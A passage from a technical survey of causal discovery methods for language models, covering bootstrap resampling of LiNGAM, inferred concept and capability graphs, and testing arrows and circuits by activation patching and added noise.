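2. Include every token from each chosen document, and include them twice if the document comes up twice.
3. Run LiNGAM on the resulting dataset.
4. Repeat many times and record how often each arrow appears.

For the multiscale bootstrap, the analyst would vary the number of documents in each resample and calculate the scale from that number. The lingam package's built-in function can't resample documents. If many documents come from the same website, it may be better to resample whole websites.

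*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models' internal representations, follows this rule by resampling clusters and "never the row", because a bootstrap over correlated rows understates the variance. One comparison had 670 generated answers per condition but only 52 prompts. The paper lacked the individual judgments needed for a cluster bootstrap, so it used 52 rather than 670 as the sample size for its interval.

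Some analysts, including Saravanan and colleagues, also resample within each chosen cluster. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) recommends against this when the aim is to estimate the correlation within clusters, because drawing the same observation twice makes a cluster look more uniform than it is. Keeping documents whole also preserves the order of their tokens. Taking one token per document is simpler, but in the example it would leave 1,000 rows instead of the equivalent of 9,800.

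A dataset's effective sample size depends on the statistic being estimated. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, estimated percentiles of a score from about 1,000 rows drawn as whole documents. The rows were worth about 217 independent rows for the median and 621 for the 95th percentile. In another dataset, the scores of questions about the same paragraph were almost uncorrelated, but indicators of whether they exceeded the 90th percentile had a correlation of 0.064. LiNGAM uses squares, higher powers or other measures of dependence, so a design effect calculated for averages may be misleading. Resampling whole documents and rerunning LiNGAM on each resample avoids the need for a design-effect formula.

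Dependence between rows can also help identify causal direction. *Sample Dependence-Aware Blind Source Separation for Linear Causal Discovery* (Kumbasar, Kumbasar and Adali, 2026) treats each noise term as a process over time. If these processes have sufficiently different patterns of correlation over time, the method can find the causal direction even when all the noise is Gaussian. It assumes that those patterns stay the same, but Lubana and colleagues found that correlations between activations change with position in the text. The method also doesn't give each unit in a layer a separate source of noise.

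Kumbasar and colleagues tested their approach on brain scans of 250 people, with 224 time points each, by resampling whole people 500 times. For each pair of seven brain networks, they compared the bootstrap probabilities of the two directions. The average gap was 0.73 for the method that used both non-Gaussianity and time, and 0.45 for DirectLiNGAM. But for one pair, the first method favoured one direction in 79 percent of resamples, while a method that used only time favoured the opposite direction in 86 percent. At least one of these two methods was wrong in most resamples, even though the resampling kept each person's data together.

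## Causal graphs inferred so far from activations and from model behaviour

LiNGAM assumes that the analyst has already measured the right variables. In an AI system, measuring them is often the hardest part, because "the ending of the story" can't be read from one coordinate of a hidden state, nor "mathematical ability" from one benchmark. Two groups have used linear non-Gaussian methods to infer both the variables and the causal arrows between them, one from activations and the other from benchmark scores. This approach, *causal representation learning*, needs more assumptions than LiNGAM, and its arrows are harder to interpret.

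### Inferring hidden variables and their arrows

Let x be what the analyst observes, such as a hidden state or a list of benchmark scores. The model is

x = Hy

y = By + e,

where y is a short list of hidden variables, B contains their effects on one another, and H converts them into the observed numbers. As in LiNGAM, the noise terms in e are independent and at most one is Gaussian.

ICA can recover the noise terms from a single dataset, but it can't separate B from H, because H can absorb any graph among the hidden variables. To separate them, the analyst needs several datasets that share H and the graph but differ in the strengths of the effects.

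For example, let y1 = e1 and y2 = b y1 + e2, with b = 1 in one dataset and b = 2 in another. For simplicity, let x equal y, although the analyst doesn't know this. ICA finds the weights on x1 and x2 that recover each noise term:

| | Weights for e1 | Weights for e2 |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| b = 2 | (1, 0) | (−2, 1) |

The weights for e1 are the same in both datasets, while the weights for e2 change by a multiple of those for e1. This shows that y1 comes first in the causal order. If y2 caused y1, the weights for e2 would stay the same instead. The method uses non-Gaussianity to identify the noise terms, then compares the datasets to find the causal order.

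An effect that was equally strong in every dataset would be undetectable, because neither row of weights would change. The strengths are also partly arbitrary, since the same weights would result if the second hidden variable were y2 − y1, with effects of 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 2. The data determine only the difference between the two effects, so even the sign of an effect depends on how the analyst defines the variables.

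### Story graphs from hidden states

In the story experiment, Chen and colleagues used three datasets: news, fairy tales and plain texts. The result is a concept graph. The noise term of a story's condition, for instance, is whatever varies about the condition that the background doesn't determine. Their algorithm, CREATOR, has five steps:

1. Run ICA on each style separately. With three hidden variables and three styles, this gives nine candidate directions.
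2. Project the hidden states from every style onto each candidate, regress the observed coordinates on the projection, and measure how strongly the residuals depend on it. Choose the candidate with the least total dependence.
3. Remove its influence from the data and repeat until all three variables have a place in the order.
4. Delete any arrow that isn't needed to explain how the noise weights differ between styles.
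5. Separate the hidden variables from one another as far as the data allow.

Steps 2 and 3 closely resemble DirectLiNGAM. The Darmois-Skitovich theorem implies that a projection is independent of its residuals in every style only if it is the noise term of a variable that none of the others cause.

Chen and colleagues compared CREATOR with LiNGCReL, which Jin and Syrgkanis published in 2024. LiNGCReL also starts with ICA, but it assumes that each noise term has the same distribution in every dataset and that no two noise terms share a distribution. It matches noise terms across datasets by their distributions, while CREATOR uses the causal order. In simulations with two to seven hidden variables and 1,000 rows per dataset, CREATOR recovered the graph more accurately, even when LiNGCReL's extra assumptions held.

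For the stories, an arrow counted as right if it matched the common-sense graph, in which the background affects the condition and both affect the ending.

| Language model | Arrows right, CREATOR | Arrows right, LiNGCReL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| TinyLlama | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-Neo | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
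| BLOOM | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 15 of 18 | 8 of 18 |

An algorithm that put the three parts in a random order and drew every arrow forward would get 9 of 18 arrows right on average, and all three right for one model in six. LiNGCReL did no better. If the six results were independent, random ordering would get 15 or more right less than 1 percent of the time, so CREATOR's total looks better than chance. But all six models were given the same generated stories, so a quirk of those stories could affect every row of the table.

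The common-sense graph is also a weak standard. Stories usually present the background first and the ending last, so a method that only detected the order of the text would score 18 of 18. CREATOR returns three unnamed variables. To label them, Chen and colleagues asked language models for keywords describing each part of each story, then chose the labelling for which a neural network could best predict the variables from the keywords. An arrow could therefore be wrong because the variables were mislabelled.

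Even with unlimited data, a recovered variable may contain any amount of one of its direct causes if that cause also influences everything the variable influences. In the common-sense graph, both the condition and the ending may be mixed in this way. The variable labelled "ending" could therefore be a mixture of all three parts, and changing it in the network might change the other two as well. Chen and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept that needs broader evaluation.

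### Relations between concepts across tokens

*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, by Song, Sun and colleagues, extends sparse autoencoders to model how concepts change from one token to the next. It models each concept's value at a token as a weighted sum of concepts at earlier tokens and other concepts at the same token, plus a noise term. The noise is the part of the value that those concepts do not predict.

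Their identification proof uses non-Gaussianity much as LiNGAM does. Correlations between activations at different tokens determine the noise terms only up to a rotation, and non-Gaussian noise rules out every rotation except those that only reorder the terms or flip their signs. The concepts may still be mixed together. To separate them, Song and colleagues assume that simultaneous effects are sparse. Each concept must either affect no other concept at the same token or affect at least one that nothing else affects.

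Several other assumptions are doubtful for real activations:

- The theorem requires at least as many activation coordinates as concepts. Sparse autoencoders usually have many more features than coordinates, so the theorem doesn't cover them.
- The coefficients must stay the same throughout the text, but the correlations that Lubana and colleagues measured changed with position.
- The equations are linear with independent noise, which is hard to reconcile with features that are usually zero and never negative.

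Song and colleagues acknowledge that language models are nonlinear. They defend the linear model by arguing that many successful interpretability methods use the same approximation, that people can understand it, and that it captures much of the variance in some contexts. It also makes the method faster. They write that earlier methods typically scale to dozens or hundreds of concepts, while interpreting a language model may require tens of thousands.

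The method was tested on synthetic data, where the true relations are known, before it was applied to real activations. The relations inferred from the real activations form a concept graph. All the activations come from one layer, so overwriting the activation for "question" at one token wouldn't change the activation for "answer" at a later token. An arrow from the first to the second may still describe how texts usually proceed.

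*Causal Differentiating Concepts* describes an algorithm that searches for directions in activation space that must change for the model to behave differently. It draws causal links only from concepts to outputs, not between concepts. A researcher can test this narrower claim directly by changing the activation.

### Component graphs and known models

Mechanistic Validity's *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)* proposes inferring a component graph from observations. The variables are the activations of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons, and each row is a prompt. NOTEARS searches for a weight matrix W that predicts every variable from the others with the smallest total squared error, plus a penalty for large weights. To exclude feedback loops, it requires

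tr(exp(W∘W)) = d,

where d is the number of variables and W∘W is W with every entry squared. The left side equals d when the graph has no loops and is larger when it has any.

NOTEARS treats noise as an error to minimise and doesn't use its shape. This has an odd consequence for direction. Suppose X and Y have variances V_X and V_Y and correlation ρ. Leaving the penalty aside, the two directions have these total errors:

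X → Y: V_X + (1 − ρ²)V_Y

Y → X: V_Y + (1 − ρ²)V_X

With two variables, the arrow with the smaller error always points towards the variable with the larger variance, so measuring one of them in different units could reverse it. If the analyst rescales both to variance 1, both directions have the same error. For attention heads, layer order is a more reliable way to determine direction.

The documented example uses 40 prompts, which give 40 rows of data. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 multilayer perceptrons, and with so few rows, a regression on 39 of these components would normally fit any other component perfectly. The penalty would still produce a sparse graph, but another set of 40 prompts could easily give a different graph.

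Mechanistic Validity proposes comparing the inferred graph with a circuit that researchers have already found by intervention, and counting the arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to make them match. This is a better ground truth than common sense. But the count needs a baseline, because an empty graph is only four edits away from a circuit with four arrows, which would fall within the proposed range for a good match. The proposal gives no results and describes any graph from NOTEARS as a hypothesis to test by patching.

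Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) had a firmer ground truth because they decoded a known linear Gaussian causal model from a transformer. They could check the decoded model against the known one, and they then altered the decoded model to test whether the network used it. LiNGAM couldn't have recovered the directions in such a model from observations, because all the noise is Gaussian. For ordinary text, nobody has a known model to compare with.

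### Capability graphs from benchmark scores

Jin and colleagues applied a similar method to behaviour. They started with the scores of 4,576 models on a public leaderboard and identified the base model behind 3,360 of them from names, architectures and parameter counts. The six benchmarks were:

- BBH, a varied set of reasoning tasks
- MMLU-Pro, questions on many academic subjects
- GPQA, difficult science questions
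- MUSR, multistep reasoning problems
- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions
- MATH Lvl 5, difficult mathematics problems

Three principal components accounted for about 97 percent of the variance in the scores, so Jin and colleagues assumed three hidden capabilities.

To control for the base model, they analysed the models derived from each base separately. Within each group, the base is constant, so it can't create correlations. The noise terms then represent differences in how people fine-tuned that base, such as using more mathematics data or more instruction examples. Some common causes may remain within each group, such as how careful a team is, which could improve or damage several capabilities together.

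The groups also serve as the different datasets that the method requires. *Hierarchical Component Analysis* (HCA) works as follows:

1. Run ICA within each group to find three noise terms, each a weighted sum of the six benchmark scores.
2. Choose an order for the noise terms in each group. With three terms and four groups, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations.
3. For each combination, find the three shared capabilities that best explain all the groups' weights, allowing each capability to depend only on earlier ones.
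4. Calculate how far the resulting noise terms are from independent, and keep the combination with the smallest misfit.

The fit was best with four groups of models, based on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Jin and colleagues left out a fifth group, based on Qwen2-7B, because it worsened the fit. They interpret the first capability, which consists mainly of BBH and MMLU-Pro, as general problem-solving. They interpret the second as instruction-following and the third, which is almost identical to the MATH score, as mathematical reasoning.

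HCA allows an arrow from every earlier capability to every later one and doesn't test whether any arrow is absent, so its main result is the order of the capabilities. The sizes of the effects depend on a further choice, because the data can't separate a capability from its ancestors. Jin and colleagues made this choice by subtracting multiples of the earlier capabilities from each later one so that the later one matched a single benchmark as closely as possible. Matching a different benchmark could change the effects, including their signs.

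The capability names are approximate too. IFEval has a weight of 0.93 in the instruction-following capability, but MATH also has a weight of 0.77, so part of that capability's association with mathematical reasoning is built into its definition.

### The size of the misfit

Jin and colleagues measure misfit with the *maximum inexactness coefficient* (MIC). Each noise term in the fitted graph is a mixture of the independent terms that ICA found, though ideally it would contain only one. For each noise term, they calculate the share of its variance that comes from the other independent terms, then average these shares over the three capabilities. The MIC is the largest of these averages among the groups. It was 0.04, and a perfect fit would give 0.

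This still allows considerable dependence between particular noise terms. For the Llama-3-8B group, the noise terms for instruction-following and mathematics have variances of 0.56 and 0.80 and a covariance of 0.26, which gives a correlation of 0.39. The corresponding correlations are 0.32 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 for Qwen2.5-14B. LiNGAM requires all of them to be zero. A hidden common cause of the two capabilities, such as careful fine-tuning, could produce correlations like these.

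The MIC is also the minimum over many combinations, computed from a selected set of base models, and it has no p-value. To estimate how small it would be by chance, an analyst could run HCA on simulated scores with no shared causal order.

A low MIC doesn't guarantee a sensible order either. Jin and colleagues also applied HCA to three mathematics subjects from MMLU, an older test of academic knowledge, and obtained an MIC of 0.02, half that of the main analysis. The first capability in the order was close to college mathematics, and elementary and high-school mathematics came after it. They call this counterintuitive, and it is hard to see why improving a model's college mathematics would improve its elementary mathematics rather than the other way round.

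### Testing the arrow to mathematics

To test the arrow from instruction-following to mathematics, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned models on IFEval prompts with answers written by GPT-4. If the arrow is right, better instruction-following should raise the MATH score. The published weights also make a numerical prediction. For Llama-3-8B, the effect of the second capability on the third is 0.27. Fine-tuning raised IFEval by 38 points and, with small changes on the other benchmarks, raised the second capability by about 35. The third should therefore have risen by about 9. The same calculation for the two Qwen models gives:

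| Base model | Change in IFEval | Predicted change in MATH | Actual change in MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +38 | +9 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +17 | +11 | +5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +19 | +12 | +3 |

Jin and colleagues regard the fine-tuning results as support for the arrow, and correctly expected a larger effect in the Qwen models. But the Qwen models gained less than half as much as predicted, and Llama did not gain at all. Gemma-2-9B, which was not one of the graph's four base models, gained 47 points on IFEval and lost 1 on MATH.

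The test isn't decisive. Jin and colleagues report one result per base model, without error bars. Training on IFEval's own prompts may also have taught the models to handle those prompts more than to follow instructions in general. A small effect on MATH would then be unsurprising. Publicly released instruction-tuned models showed larger gains on MATH, up to 26 points on average for Qwen2.5-14B, but their developers may also have trained them on mathematics.

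The other two capabilities were harder to test. Fine-tuning on BBH improved BBH scores only marginally, so it barely changed general problem-solving. Fine-tuning on mathematics often damages other abilities, so it is hard to change the third capability alone.

### How stable the order is

Jin and colleagues repeated the analysis with two more base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The capabilities associated with IFEval and MATH stayed much the same, but the first capability changed from general problem-solving to a trade-off between general reasoning and specialised skills. Jin and colleagues conclude that the arrow from instruction-following to mathematics is stable, but that the whole graph could be sensitive to the choice of base models. The claim that general problem-solving comes first is therefore much less secure.

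The two added groups had only 65 and 94 models, while each of the original four had more than 150, so sampling error may explain some of the change. Jin and colleagues also suggest that the effects may not differ enough between base models. The method can't find the order without such differences, as in the example with b = 1 and b = 2.

In another check, Jin and colleagues removed models whose average score was lower than that of their base model. The fit worsened, with the MIC rising from 0.04 to 0.13, which they attribute to the smaller remaining variation in BBH and MMLU-Pro. They report that the overall pattern was the same. But the estimated effect of instruction-following on mathematics, which had been positive in all four groups, now differed in sign between groups. Part of the original pattern may have come from failed fine-tuning that damaged several abilities at once. Such damage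 would be a real common cause of the scores, but the graph is meant to describe the relation between capabilities.

### Capabilities without arrows

Other researchers summarise the same kind of data with a few capabilities and draw no causal arrows between them. Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 BBH subtasks from the same leaderboard with a model that allows the capabilities to be correlated.

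A graph with all three arrows can exactly reproduce any set of pairwise correlations among three capabilities, whichever of the six causal orders it uses. A good fit to the correlations is therefore no evidence for an order. HCA's evidence for an order has to come from the non-Gaussian noise and the differences between base models.

Kearns found that model size explains much of what the subtasks share. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after removing the part of each score that size predicted. In a standard linear model, one dominant factor accounted for 72 percent of the subtasks' shared variance, and it tracked size fairly closely. Human intelligence tests have no comparable variable, so methods borrowed from psychology usually don't adjust for model size. Jin and colleagues largely avoid this problem, because models with the same base are normally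 the same size.

Linearity is more of a concern. Benchmark scores can't go below 0 or above 100 percent, so Kearns also tried an S-shaped relation between capabilities and scores. Two factors then replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41 and 37 percent of the shared variance, even before Kearns added size to the model. This suggests that the number of important capabilities, and what they represent, can depend on whether the analyst assumes a straight line. HCA does assume a straight line, which may be safer within one base model, where scores vary less. It would still be worth repeating HCA on scores transformed to allow for an S-shaped relation.

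*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2026) uses a small set of inferred skills to find redundant tasks, profile new models from a few tests and choose a model for a particular job. These uses don't need causal arrows, because the skills only have to predict scores. But a developer who wants to know whether training a model on instructions would improve its mathematics needs to know the effect of an intervention, which correlations can't show.

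### Adding error bars to these graphs

Chen and colleagues' table gives each story arrow a tick or a cross, and Jin and colleagues give each capability arrow a weight. Neither group reports a bootstrap probability or p-value for any arrow. Both methods could be run on resampled data, although this would be more complicated than for LiNGAM.

An analyst would resample separately within each story style or base model, then rerun the whole analysis, including ICA and the search for a causal order. For the leaderboard, the independent unit may be larger than a single model. Jin and colleagues note that the base listed for a model is often itself a fine-tuned version of another model, so many entries are closely related. Resampling whole families would account for this but leave fewer independent observations. Even if all the models were independent, by the rough rule of 64/k² rows, a group of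 150 models would need noise with an excess kurtosis k of at least about 0.65.

The analyst must also decide when arrows from different resamples count as the same arrow. The hidden variables have no fixed names, and the meaning of the first capability changed when Jin and colleagues added two base models. If its meaning also changed between resamples, counting how often "the first capability affects the second" would combine different claims. The analyst could instead use benchmarks to define the hypothesis in advance, for example that the capability closest to IFEval precedes the one closest to MATH.

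Such a bootstrap would still treat the three story styles or four base models as fixed. It would estimate how much the graph might change with other stories in the same styles, or other models fine-tuned from the same bases, but not with a new style or base. Jin and colleagues could leave out one base model at a time, because three would remain and three capabilities require at least three groups. Chen and colleagues have only three styles for three hidden variables, so they would need to add at least one style before they could leave one out.

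## Checking inferred arrows by intervening on the network

A researcher can overwrite an activation in a network thousands of times in an afternoon, so they can test LiNGAM's arrows between activations directly, without relying on LiNGAM's assumptions.

### Patching a single arrow

Suppose LiNGAM has drawn an arrow from h1 to a unit y in a later layer. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe activation patching as three forward passes. For this arrow they would be:

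1. Run the network on one input and record h1 and y.
2. Run it on a second input and record h1.
3. Run it on the first input again, overwriting h1 with its value from the second, and record y.

Any difference in y between the first and third passes comes from h1, because nothing else changed. The researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs and regresses the change in y on the change in h1.

In the earlier example, y = 0.5 h1 + 0.5 s1 + s2, where h1 is a copy of s1. Intervening on h1 gives its true effect on y, 0.5, instead of the 1 estimated from recorded data. For the false arrow between two units in the same layer, intervening gives an effect of exactly zero.

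Patching measures a total effect, while an arrow in LiNGAM's graph represents a direct one. If y = 0.5 h1 + 0.3 m, where m is another measured unit that rises by 1 whenever h1 does, then raising h1 by 1 through patching raises y by 0.8. To isolate the direct effect of 0.5, the researcher has to hold m at its original value during the third pass.

A researcher who patches in only one direction can also miss a real arrow. Suppose y is the larger of h1 and h2, and that h1 and h2 are both 1 on a normal input and 0 on an altered one. Pasting the altered value of h1 into the normal run, called noising, leaves y at 1 because h2 is still 1. Pasting the normal value of h1 into the altered run, called denoising, raises y from 0 to 1. If y were the smaller of the two, only noising would change it.

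All of this tests claims about components, not CREATOR's arrows between parts of a story or Hierarchical Component Analysis's arrows between capabilities.

### Added noise as a randomised experiment

In a randomised trial, a coin flip decides who gets the treatment, so nothing about the patients can influence it. A researcher can do the same to a network by adding an independent random number z to h1 on every run. The example becomes

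y = 0.5 (h1 + z) + 0.5 s1 + s2.

Since z is independent of s1 and s2, regressing y on z gives 0.5. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states the general principle. A noise term with no causes of its own acts as a randomised treatment, so observing its value is equivalent to imposing it:

P(y | do(z)) = P(y | z).

This regression needs none of LiNGAM's assumptions about the noise. The added noise can be Gaussian, hidden common causes don't bias the estimate, and the direction is known because the researcher chose z. But y must be regressed on z itself. If z has variance 1, regressing y on the noisy activation h1 + z instead gives 0.75, because part of the confounding comes back.

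Small noise gives imprecise estimates if y varies a lot for other reasons. With s1 and s2 of variance 1, a standard deviation of 0.1 for z and 10,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.14. Running each input twice, with and without the noise, mostly solves this. The difference in y between the two runs is exactly 0.5z here, so the variation between inputs cancels out. In a real network, the effect of h1 would differ from input to input, so some error would remain.

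If the effect is nonlinear and the added noise z is Gaussian, the regression estimates the average slope over the noisy values of h1. A simple version of LiNGAM reverses the arrow when h1 is Laplace and h2 = max(0, h1). In that case, adding noise to h1 gives a slope of 0.5, while adding noise to h2 leaves h1 unchanged.

A researcher can also add separate noise to many components at once and regress y on all the noise terms to estimate each component's total effect on y from the same runs. But more noise pushes the network further from its normal operation, and the results can depend on the amount. Méloux and colleagues added noise to GPT-2 small's token embeddings at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits they found changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between them was most erratic around 0.2.

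### Error bars for interventions

Intervening removes confounding but not sampling error, because the researcher still tests only some of the possible inputs. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small for each input on two tasks. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean effect. That variation is manageable for a single connection chosen in advance, because 100 independent inputs would reduce the standard error to about 5 percent of the mean.

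The fast approximations that most circuit searches use are worse. They estimate a patch's effect from gradients instead of performing the patch, and the standard deviation of their estimates was often larger than the mean. They also tended to underestimate the effects, and using more inputs would not fix that.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports this uncertainty by resampling matched pairs of inputs 1,000 times and using the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting estimates as the ends of each interval. It resamples pairs rather than repeated runs because rerunning a pair gives no new information about other pairs. It treats the chosen attention heads and the stock of replacement activations as fixed, and does not claim that all its intervals are correct at once. If a researcher picks heads for their large effects and then estimates those effects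 on the same inputs, such intervals will tend to be centred too high.

A bootstrap of interventions can also go wrong in its arithmetic. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) proposes keeping only the connections whose effects have a consistent sign across resamples. It draws τ resamples, calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a connection's scores, and uses the interval

μ ± 1.96 σ/√τ.

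But σ already estimates the standard error of the score. Like Prakash and colleagues' interval for their outcome rates, this interval reflects only the randomness of resampling, so increasing the resamples from 100 to 10,000 makes it ten times narrower without any new data. With enough resamples, almost any connection with a non-zero score would look consistent. The filter's 95 percent therefore isn't a confidence level for the sign of an effect, though the filter may still help to build better circuits.

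### Testing a finished circuit

Statistical testing of circuits began with a simpler question, which was whether a circuit that somebody had already published does what its discoverers say. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, derived three strict tests from the idea that a small subnetwork performs a task:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs.
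- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the score of the remaining network should be independent of the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection added at random. With many connections to test, they used the Bonferroni correction.

They tried the three tests on six circuits. The two that programmers had built into networks by hand passed all three. Of the four found in trained networks, a circuit for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test. The two in GPT-2 small, for identifying an indirect object and for choosing a later year, passed none. About half of the connections in the later-year circuit could be removed without making it less faithful to the model.

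The trained circuits were still far from arbitrary. Shi and colleagues found that the two from GPT-2 small reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections. However, a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data show no violation, and the paper didn't measure how often the tests miss a violation.

### Repeating the search

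Méloux and colleagues reran the circuit search on 100 bootstrap datasets for each combination of task and model, whereas Shi and colleagues took each circuit as given. The tasks were choosing a later year, identifying an indirect object and making a verb agree with its subject. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both, divided by the number in either. Two circuits of ten connections that share five have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. The average overlaps between bootstrap circuits were:

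| Model | Later year | Indirect object | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | not reported | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The overall average overlap was 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples, and only one of the eight combinations meets that threshold. Circuits in the larger models were less stable, while instruction tuning made little difference.

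Some of these circuits were poor descriptions of the model. The bootstrap circuits for the Llama models disagreed with the full model on 66 to 69 percent of indirect-object inputs and 75 to 80 percent of verb-agreement inputs, compared with 11 and 8 percent for GPT-2 small. When a search finds circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour, it isn't very surprising that repeating the search gives different circuits.

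Average overlap was 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts, compared with 0.56 with bootstrap datasets. In theory, bootstrap datasets should vary about as much as fresh ones of the same size, so the gap suggests that the new datasets differed from the original ones in other ways. The error rates also suggest this. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect objects, the error was 66 percent with bootstrap datasets and 15 percent with new ones. The bootstrap overlap may therefore exaggerate how much a circuit would change if a researcher collected more data of the same kind.

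Choices about the method could matter even more than the data. Méloux and colleagues ran the search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with seven combinations of settings and compared each result with the median circuit. These are five of the results for choosing a later year:

| How the search scores a connection | How it combines inputs | Replacement activation | Connections | Disagreement with model | Overlap with median circuit |
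|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients averaged between two inputs | Sum | Average | 28 | 19% | 1.00 |
| Gradients averaged between two inputs | Sum | From altered input | 16 | 20% | 0.57 |
| Gradient at one input | Sum | From altered input | 23 | 20% | 0.42 |
| Gradients averaged between two sets of activations | Sum | From altered input | 17 | 20% | 0.10 |
| Gradients averaged between two inputs | Median | From altered input | 10 | 20% | 0.09 |

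Changing only the replacement activation reduced the overlap to 0.57. When the median over inputs also replaced the sum, the overlap fell to 0.09, with the 10-connection circuit sharing only three connections with the 28-connection one. The choice of gradients had an effect of similar size. For the indirect-object task, one nine-connection circuit shared only one connection with the six-connection median circuit. The circuits for verb agreement varied less, with every overlap above 0.5.

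The last column varies greatly while the disagreement with the model barely changes, so the researcher could not have used a faithfulness score to choose which of these circuits to report.

The circuits may share a stable core of connections. Across 330 circuits for GPT-2 small with many settings varied at once, only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared, and the most common one appeared in 91.5 percent of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap measure gives a marginal connection as much weight as a central one.

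Patching one arrow chosen in advance avoids most of this instability, because it estimates a single effect and involves no ranking. The search has to rank thousands of connections and keep only those above a cut-off, so small errors in scores near the cut-off change the circuit.

### The replacement activation

Patching replaces neuron activations with chosen values, and different values can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions.

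Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and this had no effect. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically deviating by 0.12 from an average size of about 2.5. The model depended on the neurons being on, but they apparently carried no information about any particular city.

Replacing an activation with its value from another input is a better check of a LiNGAM arrow than setting it to zero. LiNGAM infers arrows from how activations vary across inputs, so the intervention should keep the activation within the range seen across those inputs, and zero may lie far outside it.

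Even setting neurons to realistic values can have unintended effects. In a second experiment, Yavuz asked three models two-step questions, such as who the uncle of the main character of *The Lion King* is (Scar). Replacing 12 neurons' activations with those from the question "Who is the main character?" made the models prefer Simba to Scar, and the same procedure worked in 28 of 32 such questions. Activations from unrelated two-step questions also greatly weakened the right answer, so part of the effect was general disruption rather than the transfer of a particular name.

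Shi and colleagues found that when they replaced activations with ones from altered inputs, removing the whole of GPT-2 small did less damage than removing only the indirect-object or later-year circuit. The anomaly disappeared when they used zeros instead.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require choosing a single replacement activation. It uses mathematical verification to certify that a circuit stays within a set tolerance of the full model for every replacement activation that a continuous range of inputs could produce. The guarantee has no sampling error, but it holds only for the reference inputs and range the researcher specified.

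### Several circuits for one behaviour

Different sets of components can account for the same behaviour. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each two-step question. Among the questions where the full set changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it on 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found the same thing at the level of whole circuits. They gave five models repeated sequences of words of different frequencies and extracted 75 circuits for copying the sequences. The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but these differences did not appear to reflect separate mechanisms. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and in the four larger models a shared core achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits'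 performance. As a check, they trained small models to use two separate mechanisms, and their method detected the difference.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. If a model's decision is roughly a sum of contributions from many connections, there are so many subsets of connections that some with little overlap will have nearly the same sum. As long as the decision isn't too close to a tie, those subsets lead to the same prediction.

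A task can also depend on a circuit that isn't specific to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared six tasks in five models. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by about as much as removing another task's circuit, because the circuits shared most of their attention heads and multilayer perceptrons.

If h1 and another unit carry the same information, patching either one alone may change y little, even though y uses both. A patch with no effect therefore refutes the claim that changing h1 alone changes y under those conditions, but it doesn't show that h1 has no role.

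Successful patches need controls as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A useful control is to run the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the network. Patching will correctly confirm some arrows in the copy, because its activations do affect one another. But if the copy yields as many strong arrows as the trained network, with equally convincing labels, the trained network's arrows aren't evidence of anything it learned.

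### What a certificate would have to state

A certificate for an arrow would first have to say what kind of claim it makes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish three, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

| Claim | Example | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | On these documents, y is higher when h1 is higher | Recorded activations |
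| Effect of an intervention | Overwriting h1 with a higher value raises y on average | Patching or added noise on a sample of inputs |
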